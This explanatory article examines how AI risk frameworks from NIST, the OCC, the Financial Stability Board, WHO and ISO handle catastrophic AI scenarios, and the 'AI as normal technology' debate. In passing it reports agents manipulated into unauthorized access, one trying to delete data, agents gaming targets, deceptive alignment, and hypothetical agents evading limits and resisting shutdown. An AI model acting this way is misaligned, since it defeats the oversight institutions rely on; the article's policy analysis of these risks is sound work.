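# Why practitioner risk frameworks discount catastrophic AI scenarios

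## Risk frameworks and catastrophic AI scenarios

A practitioner risk framework guides people who deploy, supervise or audit artificial intelligence (AI) in identifying, ranking and controlling its risks. Banks, hospitals, public bodies and other users of AI rely on such frameworks to decide which systems to adopt and what safeguards to use. Most of the guidance deals with errors, bias, privacy, security and supplier failure. It gives much less room to catastrophic AI scenarios, in which AI contributes to harm on a national or global scale. To discount a scenario is to give it little or no weight, and people disagree about whether practitioners are right to discount these.

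### Who writes the guidance and who uses it

The most general documents come from standards bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 31000, which covers risk of every kind in any organisation, and a separate standard for AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now revising it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose models. Those standards were written for narrow AI, meaning software for one kind of task, such as scoring loan applications.

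Sector guidance adapts the general documents to one field. In finance, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published 12 draft practices in June 2026 and the final version in October. The practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and exposure, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). American banks also have a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which government and industry developed together. It adapts NIST's framework to the rules and operations of finance, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*.

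Adapting NIST's framework for the financial sector largely means adding detail. The original has three tiers of increasingly specific outcomes. According to the Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation*, an industry body's reply to the Financial Stability Board's draft, the financial version adds a fourth tier with control objectives, sample controls and the evidence a bank should be able to show. A compliance officer works mainly from this fourth tier, so a risk in a general framework can still have no effect on a bank if nobody writes a control for it.

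Inside the bank, the board decides how much risk to accept, risk managers keep the lists of risks, and auditors check that the controls exist. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, write a different kind of document about the dangers of their models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These documents govern what the developer does before and after it releases a model, but not the bank's procedures.

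### From a risk to a control

Suppose a bank buys an AI agent from a software company to handle disputed card payments. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using other software. This one reads customers' messages, looks up transactions and issues refunds up to a fixed limit. It runs on a frontier developer's model, and nobody at the bank has seen how that model works inside.

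Frameworks divide up the bank's job differently, but in practice the sequence is much the same. Ziosi and colleagues follow the ISO standards and use five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

During planning, before listing any risks, the bank decides what the agent is for, whose losses count and how much risk it will tolerate. The board can also rule out some uses. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026 draft) gives fully automated decisions in critical business areas as an example. These choices matter for catastrophic scenarios because a bank that counts only its own losses and its customers' excludes most of the damage from a national disaster.

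Next, staff identify what could go wrong. The agent might pay the wrong person, leak account details or treat some groups of customers worse than others. The supplier might change the underlying model without adequate notice, which the Financial Stability Board also raises as a problem. Staff record each risk in a risk register, along with its rating, owner and controls.

Then comes the rating. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

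risk = probability × consequence

Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent has a 20% chance each year of a refund error costing $500,000. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. Suppose also that an AI-driven collapse of the payment system has a one in 100,000 chance each year and would cost the country $100 billion. The country's expected loss from a collapse is $1 million a year, ten times as much. But a bank with $5 billion of capital cannot lose more than its capital, so its own expected loss from a collapse is at most $50,000 a year, half its expected loss from refund errors. The collapse therefore correctly ranks above the refund error for the country and below it for the bank.

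The standards differ on whose harm to count. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice means the organisation's objectives. A safety guide from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues give the safety guide priority for frontier AI, but a bank's risk department is more likely to start from ISO 31000's broader business definition.

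NIST suggests estimating the likelihood and size of each impact from expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. The bank will soon have thousands of refunds to count, but it has no record of payment systems collapsing because of AI, so the one-in-100,000 figure above could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. NIST warns that failing to measure a risk does not show that it is high or low. Many organisations avoid exact numbers and use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a band of likelihood with a band of severity.

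After a risk is rated, someone has to own it, and the owner needs enough authority and budget to act on it. In a bank, the head of payments might own refund errors, the head of security attacks on the agent, and the purchasing department the supplier's failure. It is hard to say who in the bank would have the authority or budget to address a loss of control over AI in general.

Last, the owner chooses a response. NIST lists four: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept. The bank can mitigate the refund risk by lowering the agent's limit, transfer some of the cost to an insurer, avoid the risk by keeping the agent away from payments, or accept a small loss. Ziosi and colleagues don't count transfer and acceptance as mitigation, since neither reduces the harm itself. That seems especially right for catastrophes, because a contract can shift the cost to the supplier but does nothing for anyone else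 who would be hurt if the payment system failed. The bank also records any remaining risk, monitors the agent's performance, and gives a named person the means to switch it off.

### Error, misuse and misalignment

The agent can fail because it is not capable enough. For example, it might misread a date and refund a customer twice. Such ordinary errors resemble the faults that banks have long handled in other software.

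Misuse starts with someone who wants to do harm. For example, a fraudster hides an instruction in a message to a bank, and the bank's agent follows it and sends the fraudster money. DIGIT describes a case from the Financial Stability Board's final report in which a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to access systems they weren't authorized to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

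Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. For example, an agent that handles disputes may learn to close them without investigating if its training rewarded closing cases. No attacker is involved, and the agent may be very competent. In practice, the boundary between misalignment and other failures is unclear, and the definition even covers some ordinary errors. A useful test is whether the system has the wrong aim or pursues its aim badly. The Financial Stability Board lists "goal misalignment" alongside insufficient information as a cause of wrong decisions by agents, so sector guidance can treat misalignment as an operational fault without considering catastrophe.

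How much harm follows is a separate matter from the cause:

| Cause | Local failure | National or global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The agent refunds a customer twice | Agents at many banks make the same mistake at once, and payments stop across a country |
| Misuse | A fraudster tricks the agent into paying out | Attackers use AI to disable several countries' payment networks |
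| Misalignment | The agent closes disputes without investigating them | Agents in many institutions get round their limits and resist attempts to stop them |

Most arguments about catastrophic AI concern the step from the middle column to the right-hand one. An agent that cheats on refunds shows that misalignment happens, but not that misaligned agents could bring down a payment system. That would also require far greater access, a fault common to many systems, and many people failing to contain the problem. The common fault is among the easier conditions to picture. The Cyber Risk Institute notes that several parts of finance may come to depend on a few similar models, and that a severe failure in one could spread across the sector.

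Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, reviewed the existing definitions and found no agreement on how capable a system would have to be, or on whether people could regain control afterwards. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes cases where they could, while the *International AI Safety Report* has used the term for cases with no clear way to regain control.

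Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain, and that fall short of the economic threshold the US government uses to mark a national-level event. If the bank's agent went on issuing refunds for an hour after staff told it to stop, that would be a deviation. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and of the greatest severity, such as human extinction. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are rough, but the scale separates a bank error from human extinction, which the phrase "loss of control" alone does not. They also count both misalignment and ordinary malfunction as possible triggers, so solving misalignment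 would not remove the danger entirely.

Thresholds for "catastrophe" vary just as much. One forecaster's probability of human extinction can be far lower than another's probability of a national emergency without the two disagreeing, because they are estimating different events.

### Three forms of discounting

The bank could give a catastrophic scenario little weight in three ways, and they leave different traces in its paperwork.

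The bank excludes the catastrophic AI scenario at the planning stage by limiting its assessment to customer harm, legal breaches and operating losses. Because nobody writes the scenario down, a later reader of the risk register cannot tell whether staff considered and dropped it or never thought of it.

A catastrophic scenario may be listed in the risk register but given a low score. For example, a risk manager might enter "agents on a shared model act against instructions at many banks", find no past case, and rate the likelihood as very low, which puts the item below the bank's threshold for action. The entry at least records an estimate that someone can challenge and revise when new evidence arrives.

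An organisation can accept that a risk may be real but assign it to another body. Its risk register might list the developer as responsible for the safety of the model, or the financial regulator as responsible for failures across the financial system. This is often sensible. The Cyber Risk Institute argues that practices inside single institutions may not fully address system-wide risks, and asks the Financial Stability Board to consider analysing them further. But assigning the risk works only if the other body accepts responsibility and has the information it needs. NIST observes that developers often do not know how customers will use their systems, and it holds that everyone involved shares responsibility. The developer can study the model but does not know what the bank has connected it to, while the bank knows this but cannot study the model.

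None of this shows what a framework's writers believe, so learning what practitioners think requires asking them. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and the 2026 edition leaves them out. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI and wanted to complement other assessments, so the omission is no reason to think they stopped believing in bias. A banking guide that omits catastrophe might likewise reflect a limited legal mandate, an agreed division of labour, a rule about evidence, or a belief that the scenario is fantasy. In its supplement on generative AI, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, NIST promises to add risks in later versions as "empirical evidence indicates" them. A person can follow that rule while privately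 being quite worried about risks it leaves out.

### Five explanations

Five explanations for the discount recur:

- The evidence for catastrophic AI scenarios is too thin to support requirements on ordinary users of AI.
- Frontier developers and governments should own the risk, because they can act on it and a bank or hospital mostly cannot.
- Practitioners misjudge the risk, because people are poor at judging hazards they have never experienced.
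- Organisations screen the risk out, because their routines and incentives favour problems that are familiar and close at hand.
- Scoring methods rank the risk too low, because they handle rare and enormous losses badly.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The bank's risk manager may have no incidents to point to, may assume that the developer is handling the risk, and may answer to a committee that wants a short risk register. If the risk grid has a bottom band marked "rare", the manager would then put the catastrophic scenario there and give it little weight.

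These explanations bear differently on whether the discount is a mistake. If the evidence really is too thin, or if another body is better placed to do the work and is actually doing it, the bank may be right to leave the scenario out. Misjudgement, organisational screening and faulty scoring are criticisms of how the bank reached its answer. They are reasons to re-examine the answer, but a manager who ignored the scenario for bad reasons could still have given it about the right weight.

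## What published guidance says about catastrophic AI

Practitioner guidance discounts catastrophic AI scenarios less consistently than the five explanations assume. Some documents omit catastrophic misalignment but cover other disasters, and some recommend controls that would help against a misaligned system without addressing misaligned systems specifically.

A framework can explicitly exclude catastrophic misalignment, omit it without comment, assign it to another body, or include it. Omission is the hardest of these to prove, since a single line in an annex can disprove it. Summaries from law firms and consultancies can show what a framework contains, but they are poor evidence that it leaves something out. Low risk scores for catastrophic misalignment mostly come later, when an organisation applies the guidance to its own systems.

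### NIST's exclusion clause

The clearest exclusion is in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, which supplements the 2023 framework. A profile applies the general framework to one setting or technology, in this case AI that produces text, images, computer code and other content. This profile is for every sector, so a bank, a hospital and a ministry can all use it.

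NIST says its July 2024 profile focuses on risks that had "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time. The profile does not consider "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced, future systems.

The clause doesn't mention misalignment, so what it excludes depends on the scenario. A payments agent that closes disputes without investigating them stays in scope because it is hardly speculative, since researchers had for years recorded AI systems gaming their targets. The clause excludes agents that get round their limits in many institutions at once and resist attempts to stop them, because that would have needed far more capable systems than anyone had in 2024.

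The scope clause also excludes catastrophic scenarios before anyone has estimated their probability or magnitude. A page earlier, NIST describes some risks as "more speculative and therefore uncertain". But NIST defines risk as a combination of probability and magnitude, so an uncertain risk is still a risk, and could be a large one. NIST bases the clause on a lack of evidence, not on a finding that the risk is small. Just before the clause, it concedes that some risks of generative AI are unknown and that the science of measuring AI is immature.

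### Was the evidence rule applied evenly?

NIST then defines twelve categories of risk. Ten are fairly familiar: confident false statements, violent or hateful content, leaks of personal data, environmental harm, bias, over-reliance on AI, disinformation, breaches of intellectual property, abusive imagery and opaque suppliers. Another is information security, which includes AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. The remaining category is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

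NIST's generative AI profile warns that the technology "may enable" malicious actors to get weapons of mass destruction more easily, but it describes this danger partly as a future one. It cites research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. NIST infers from this that the models of the time did not substantially raise the likelihood of an attack. The profile describes some capabilities as "beyond the reach of existing GAI tools" and recommends monitoring them.

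Whether the weapons category satisfies the clause depends on what NIST meant by an evidence base. If NIST meant evidence that a danger is real, the category had little of it in July 2024 and arguably belonged with the other speculative risks. The category passes easily if it was enough for someone to have run experiments on the question.

But on that looser reading, loss of control also qualifies. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The model was ineffective at all three. As with biological attacks, researchers tested for a grave danger and got a reassuring result for current models. NIST gave a category to the weapons risk but not to loss of control.

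President Biden's October 2023 executive order directed NIST to write the profile and defined a class of "dual-use" models by the serious dangers they might pose. Its examples were help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control through deception. The profile includes the start of that definition in a footnote but omits the examples. Its twelve categories cover the weapons and the cyberattacks, but none of their definitions mentions a system evading human control.

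In another footnote in the profile, NIST sorts the categories under headings taken partly from the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in May 2024. That report discussed loss of control as a type of malfunction, alongside bias and unreliable products. NIST's list of malfunctions includes bias and false statements but not loss of control.

There is a decent defence of treating the risk of chemical and biological weapons differently from the risk of losing control of AI. States and terrorists have made and used such weapons, so AI only has to make a known kind of attack easier, whereas nobody had ever lost control of an AI system on a national scale. Governments also have agencies that study weapons and can check claims about them. The working group that advised NIST had a narrow brief, covering governance, the origin of online content, testing before release,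 and the disclosure of incidents. Any of this might justify the difference, but none of it follows from the rule NIST stated, and by that rule the treatment was uneven.

The exclusion also fits poorly with the 2023 framework that the profile supplements. In that framework, NIST tells organisations to safely stop developing or deploying a system where "catastrophic risks are present" until they can manage those risks. It also asks them to consider ways of tracking risks that current techniques cannot measure well. A compliance officer who uses both documents has an instruction to stop when a catastrophic risk is present, but a catalogue of risks that excludes one kind of catastrophe.

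A rule based on the evidence available when it was written needs regular revision, and this profile does not seem to have been revised recently. *NIST AI 600-1*, an unsigned web guide named after the profile's official number, recorded no changes to the profile and no extension to agents as of the first quarter of 2026. It describes a February 2026 initiative by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the first sign that guidance on agents would follow. The guide is weak evidence because it is unsigned, and NIST may have acted since. Still, an organisation following the profile in early 2026 was relying on a view of the evidence from mid-2024, before most companies had any agents to supervise.

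### "Super Intelligence" at the bank regulator

OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework for inspecting banks' ordinary use of AI, not a plan for machines that far outperform people, which is what AI researchers usually mean by "superintelligence." The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued the framework to its examiners on November 4.

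In a footnote, OCC explains that "Super Intelligence" refers to the technologies that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The new name follows an executive order from earlier in the autumn. The uses OCC has in mind include credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The term therefore covers even a chatbot that answers questions about overdrafts, and its use in the title doesn't show that OCC has begun to address catastrophic scenarios.

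The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it does not require banks to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. It reasons that AI adds to or changes risks that banks already manage, such as bad loans, breaches of the law and failures of internal systems. This is sensible for most purposes, since a mistaken refund is the same kind of loss whatever software caused it. But it leaves catastrophic AI scenarios without an obvious category. A risk manager who wanted to record one would probably have to enter it as an operational risk, a category that also covers power cuts and clerical errors.

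The framework also doesn't imply any requirement to add up AI risk across a bank. Suppose ten departments each run an agent on the same frontier model. Each department might reasonably find its own agent's failure tolerable, but a fault in the model could affect all ten agents at once, and nobody would see the combined loss without putting the ten assessments together. The same problem arises on a larger scale when ten banks share a model.

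The framework is more promising in how it ranks systems. OCC suggests that banks classify an AI use by its potential consequences, how much agency they have given the system, and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. In OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

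Risk managers can rank an agent this way without deciding why it might misbehave, so a manager who thinks misalignment is science fiction could reach the same answer as a colleague who worries about it a great deal. For example, a bank's agent for disputed payments moves money, acts alone up to its limit, and handles too many cases for staff to read them all. It ranks high on each of OCC's factors whether the worry is a misread date, a fraudster or a misaligned goal. It would rank lower if it could only draft replies for a clerk to approve.

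The weak point is the low weight on sophistication, because capability is a large part of the danger in catastrophic misalignment in particular. A drafting assistant is harmless as long as it can only draft, but a very capable model might get into systems the bank never meant to connect. Its permissions on paper would then understate what it could do. The life insurer in the Financial Stability Board's case study found something similar when it tested its agents.

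Other parts of the framework would be useful in the early stages of a loss of control. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover both average performance and "low-frequency events" that could cause material harm. For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect, contain and suspend a failing system, and how it would recover. The factors for ranking a use include whether its effects can be reversed and what other systems depend on it. Internal reports may include concentrations of risk. An examiner would therefore have grounds to ask about ten departments sharing a model.

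The framework is optional, and Morrison Foerster stress that it sets no enforceable standards and no new expectations for banks. It also measures harm mostly at the level of the firm, in terms such as customer and financial impact. A bank that used the framework well would have better controls on its AI agents but might still never consider a national collapse.

A few months earlier, the same regulator had left these systems out of its guidance on model risk, meaning the losses a bank can suffer from relying on a faulty model. The OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced their long-standing guidance on April 17. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the new text as calling generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and so outside its scope. The exclusion applied to products that banks were already buying, not to distant catastrophes,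 and the November framework filled part of the gap. Regulators sometimes leave a subject out because they intend to deal with it separately, and an exclusion clause alone does not show whether they will.

### The Financial Stability Board and the FCA

The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that spread across borders. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the board did not develop its draft practices to address the risks of frontier models, although it expected some of the practices to help institutions respond to those risks. A bank can read this as an exclusion, but a milder one than NIST's, because the board did not call the risks speculative.

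Several practices in the Financial Stability Board's June draft would help with catastrophic AI risks. The board suggests stronger measures for institutions that are large, complex and highly connected to others, which addresses some of the harm beyond a single firm. It also recommends including AI scenarios in cybersecurity tests and exercises, and managing the risk of depending on a few suppliers. A footnote mentions the misuse of models that can find security flaws and produce working attacks by themselves. The board asked respondents whether the draft had missed any substantive risks, so anyone who thought it should cover catastrophic misalignment could say so in a formal response.

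The final version, published on October 15, has more on agents. According to DIGIT, the board is worried that as agents gain autonomy they may behave unexpectedly, exceed their authority or damage the systems they are connected to. That describes misaligned behaviour quite well, though it doesn't use the term or extend to a national scale. The board also wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. In the bank's case, a trigger might be any refund above $500 or any payment to a new account. It would help against a misaligned agent only if the payment system enforced it, because an agent left to apply the trigger itself could ignore it.

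Between the draft and the final version, the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Bailey called the cyber risk from frontier AI the most immediate concern for the global financial system. He urged financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Yet the board kept frontier models outside the purpose of its practices for firms.

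This looks more like a division of labour than disbelief. It still affects banks' controls, because a compliance officer is more likely to base them on a list of practices than on a letter to ministers. The letter is also about cyber disruption, where much of the danger comes from attackers. It overlaps with misalignment because it followed security tests in which, Martin notes, advanced models from several organisations targeted third parties' systems without authorisation. But Bailey's "severe scenarios" are much less extreme than AI systems that nobody can stop.

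Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, took a different approach in October 2026. *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from the FCA's supervisory work, its contact with industry, and schemes in which firms try out AI under its supervision. An advantage of this approach is that every example is something a real firm has done. But it favours problems that firms have already met, much as NIST's evidence rule does, even if nobody intends to exclude anything. A firm cannot supply a case study of a catastrophe that has not happened, though it could supply one of a drill.

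### Health care and the ISO standards

Health guidance tends to divide the work of managing AI risks among several bodies. In January 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) published *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health: guidance on large multi-modal models*, which covers generative systems that can take in and produce several types of data. Its more than 40 recommendations cover a model's development, government approval and use in clinics. WHO warns about false or biased answers, staff who trust the system too readily, and cyberattacks. It asks governments to have an agency assess and approve models for health care, and to require independent audits after release if a model is used on a large scale.

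WHO assigns responsibility for the safety of the underlying model largely to the developer and the government rather than the hospital. This is reasonable because a hospital cannot inspect a frontier model. WHO also names the bodies it wants to act and tells them what to do, which makes its guidance more useful than a risk register that only lists "the developer" as owner, though those bodies may not have done the work.

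The two main international standards on AI risk are more abstract. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, adapts the general advice of ISO 31000 to AI. It lists possible sources of risk, such as a complex environment, a high level of automation or a lack of transparency, and an organisation has to build its own scenarios from them. Starting from "level of automation", a team could develop a scenario in which agents resist being switched off, or it could consider only an agent that issues too many refunds.

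ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets them. One requirement, which bears directly on catastrophe, is to assess the potential consequences of the organisation's AI systems for individuals, groups and societies. This is broader than the bank's own losses, which were why a national payments collapse ranked below refund errors in the earlier example. However, the organisation designs the assessment itself. An auditor can check that a bank considered the consequences for society, but would find it hard to fail a bank that covered them in half a page and reported no serious concerns.

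The documents differ more in their treatment of catastrophic misalignment than the premise of a general discount would suggest:

| Document | Treatment of catastrophic misalignment | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| NIST profile, 2024 | Excludes it | Lack of empirical evidence for risks from future systems |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Includes catastrophic risk in general | Tells organisations to stop where such risks are present |
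| OCC framework | Covers it indirectly | Ranks AI uses by consequence, whatever the cause of failure |
| Financial Stability Board practices | Leave it outside their main purpose | Not written for the risks of frontier models |
| WHO guidance | Reassigns the safety of the model | Developers and governments can act on it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Leaves it to the organisation | Requires an assessment of consequences for societies |

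### The Berkeley profiles

While NIST was still drafting its framework, Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed additions to it in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022). The paper recommended that risk assessments check for factors that could lead to catastrophic harm. These include the potential for correlated failures, in which many important services break down together for the same reason, and for damaging uses that the developer never intended. They also include badly specified goals, such as a crude short-term measure used in place of what people really want.

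These factors correspond roughly to catastrophic error, misuse and misalignment. The bank can use them even though nobody can reliably say whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in 100,000 or one in a thousand. It can ask whether other banks' payment agents run on the same model, whether an outsider could turn the bank's agent to another purpose, and whether training rewarded the agent for closing cases. Staff can answer most of these questions, if necessary by asking the supplier. A "yes" gives the bank a reason to look further, though it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

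The Berkeley group turned its proposals into a full profile for general-purpose AI in 2023 and has since extended the approach to agents. The 2023 profile follows the structure of NIST's framework, so organisations that already use the framework can add the new material under the existing headings. It advises organisations to consider whether a system could cause severe or catastrophic harm, and to keep tracking important risks that they cannot yet measure. NIST's 2024 profile would leave out some of those risks for lack of evidence.

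The Berkeley researchers assign each task to whichever organisation in the supply chain has the best information and the most ability to act. For most catastrophic factors this is the developer, and the profile is mainly for developers of the largest models. A bank would be a secondary user and would keep the tasks it knows more about than the developer does, such as recording which of its systems an agent can reach.

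The profiles have no official standing, and bank examiners don't have to ask about them. But the first profile appeared about eight months before NIST published its exclusion clause, and NIST had received the 2022 proposals while it was writing the original framework. A worked method for including catastrophic risks was therefore available to NIST when it decided to exclude the speculative ones.

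## The view that guidance should cover only demonstrated risks

NIST left speculative risks out of its generative AI profile for lack of evidence. It applied this rule unevenly, but there is a good case for it, because guidance for ordinary users of AI has to lead to actions that one person can take and another can check.

Epic, which makes medical records systems, sold hospitals a tool to predict which patients were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) recount in *AI as Normal Technology*. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly using the treatment to predict the illness. A hospital can protect itself against this kind of fault by running the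 tool for a month without showing doctors the results, counting the cases it misses, and refusing to switch it on if there are too many. An auditor can check the hospital's count of missed cases.

Suppose the guidance for the hospital also covered a loss of control over AI in general. Experts don't agree on how this would happen, so staff would not know which system to test or what result would count as a failure. They would probably write a paragraph for the policy manual, and the auditor would confirm that the paragraph exists. That could be worse than doing nothing if it left the board thinking somebody had dealt with the problem.

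The risk committee's time is also limited. Any hour it spends on loss of control is taken from the sepsis tool, and patients are already dying of missed sepsis. Someone can hold this view because they think a hospital can do nothing testable about an AI catastrophe, even if they don't think one is impossible or very unlikely.

The weak point in this argument is that a control can be testable even when the scenario that prompted it is not. Nobody can test a hospital's defences against a worldwide loss of control over AI, but staff can easily test whether they can switch off every AI system in the building within ten minutes. Requiring guidance to be testable rules out vague duties, but it doesn't rule out drills and off switches proposed with a catastrophe in mind.

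### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have given the most developed version of the evidence-based view. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. They argue that it may transform society, but that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They offer this as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat the technology.

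The prediction depends on slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and the long process in which people and firms change how they work. Methods can improve quickly while the rest lags. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm, partly because regulators insist on it. If they are right, banks and hospitals should see most problems first in small deployments and have time to revise their guidance.

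They also want to control AI mainly where people use it. In their account, the fear is that greater capability will lead to greater power, and then to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit the system's power, whereas people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it the right aims. For the bank's payments agent, limiting its power would mean giving it access only to the systems it needs, making refunds reversible, and halting it automatically when refunds pass a threshold. Stock markets adopted similar circuit breakers after the "flash crash" of 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor see only a small role for having a person approve every action, because that person tends to start approving actions without checking them.

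They describe catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they consider, but they define "speculative" more carefully than NIST does. They call a risk speculative if its true level might be zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or it wasn't, and more measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no observation is likely to show that the risk is zero. Under this definition, a speculative risk can be large, and the natural response is to investigate it, as astronomers did with YR4, rather than ignore it.

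Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk of catastrophic misalignment might be zero because organisations give important work only to systems that have done well at lesser tasks. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory.

The harder case is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and causes harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem. They expect defenders to have the advantage because defenders can examine a system's internals and use other AI to check it. This seems to me the central point of the argument.

 

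Giving an AI system more authority after good behaviour is safe only if its conduct in low-stakes work predicts its conduct in high-stakes work, which isn't the case for a deceptive system. A bank that raises its AI agent's limit from $50 to $50,000 after a year without problems is well protected against incompetence but much less protected against deception.

Where prevention fails, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend relying on resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Examples include early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences for critical infrastructure. Most of these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be like. They acknowledge that wide access to open models is an exception, because it would help defenders if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

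If the main defences belong at the point of use, banks and hospitals have to run many of them. The normal-technology view supports leaving superintelligence out of a bank's guidance, but not leaving out the risk that an agent ignores instructions.

### Replies to critics

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress to superintelligence, put much of his criticism in terms of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that a system cannot remove bottlenecks in the outside world by improving its own design. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. If so, they expect to be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*,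 defends the framework "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. A risk manager who relies on the framework should therefore watch for one.

*AI is not normal technology* grants that AI's effects may arrive slowly at first, but calls it a non sequitur to infer that the technology is normal. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson similarly agreed about the slow effects on jobs but was much more worried about danger, because AI develops capabilities that even its developers don't foresee.

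*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan's (2026) answer to Thompson, says that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They don't expect a smooth transition, and they say schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

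The incidents of summer 2026 further challenged the framework. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Yet the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were still under evaluation. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded with what they call a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Two months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still described alignment as only one of many defences, and resilience as the most neglected.

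### The objection to probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they point out that a car insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small ones using well-understood physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither similar past events nor a reliable theory, so they must rely on personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a low estimate from the expert forecasters.

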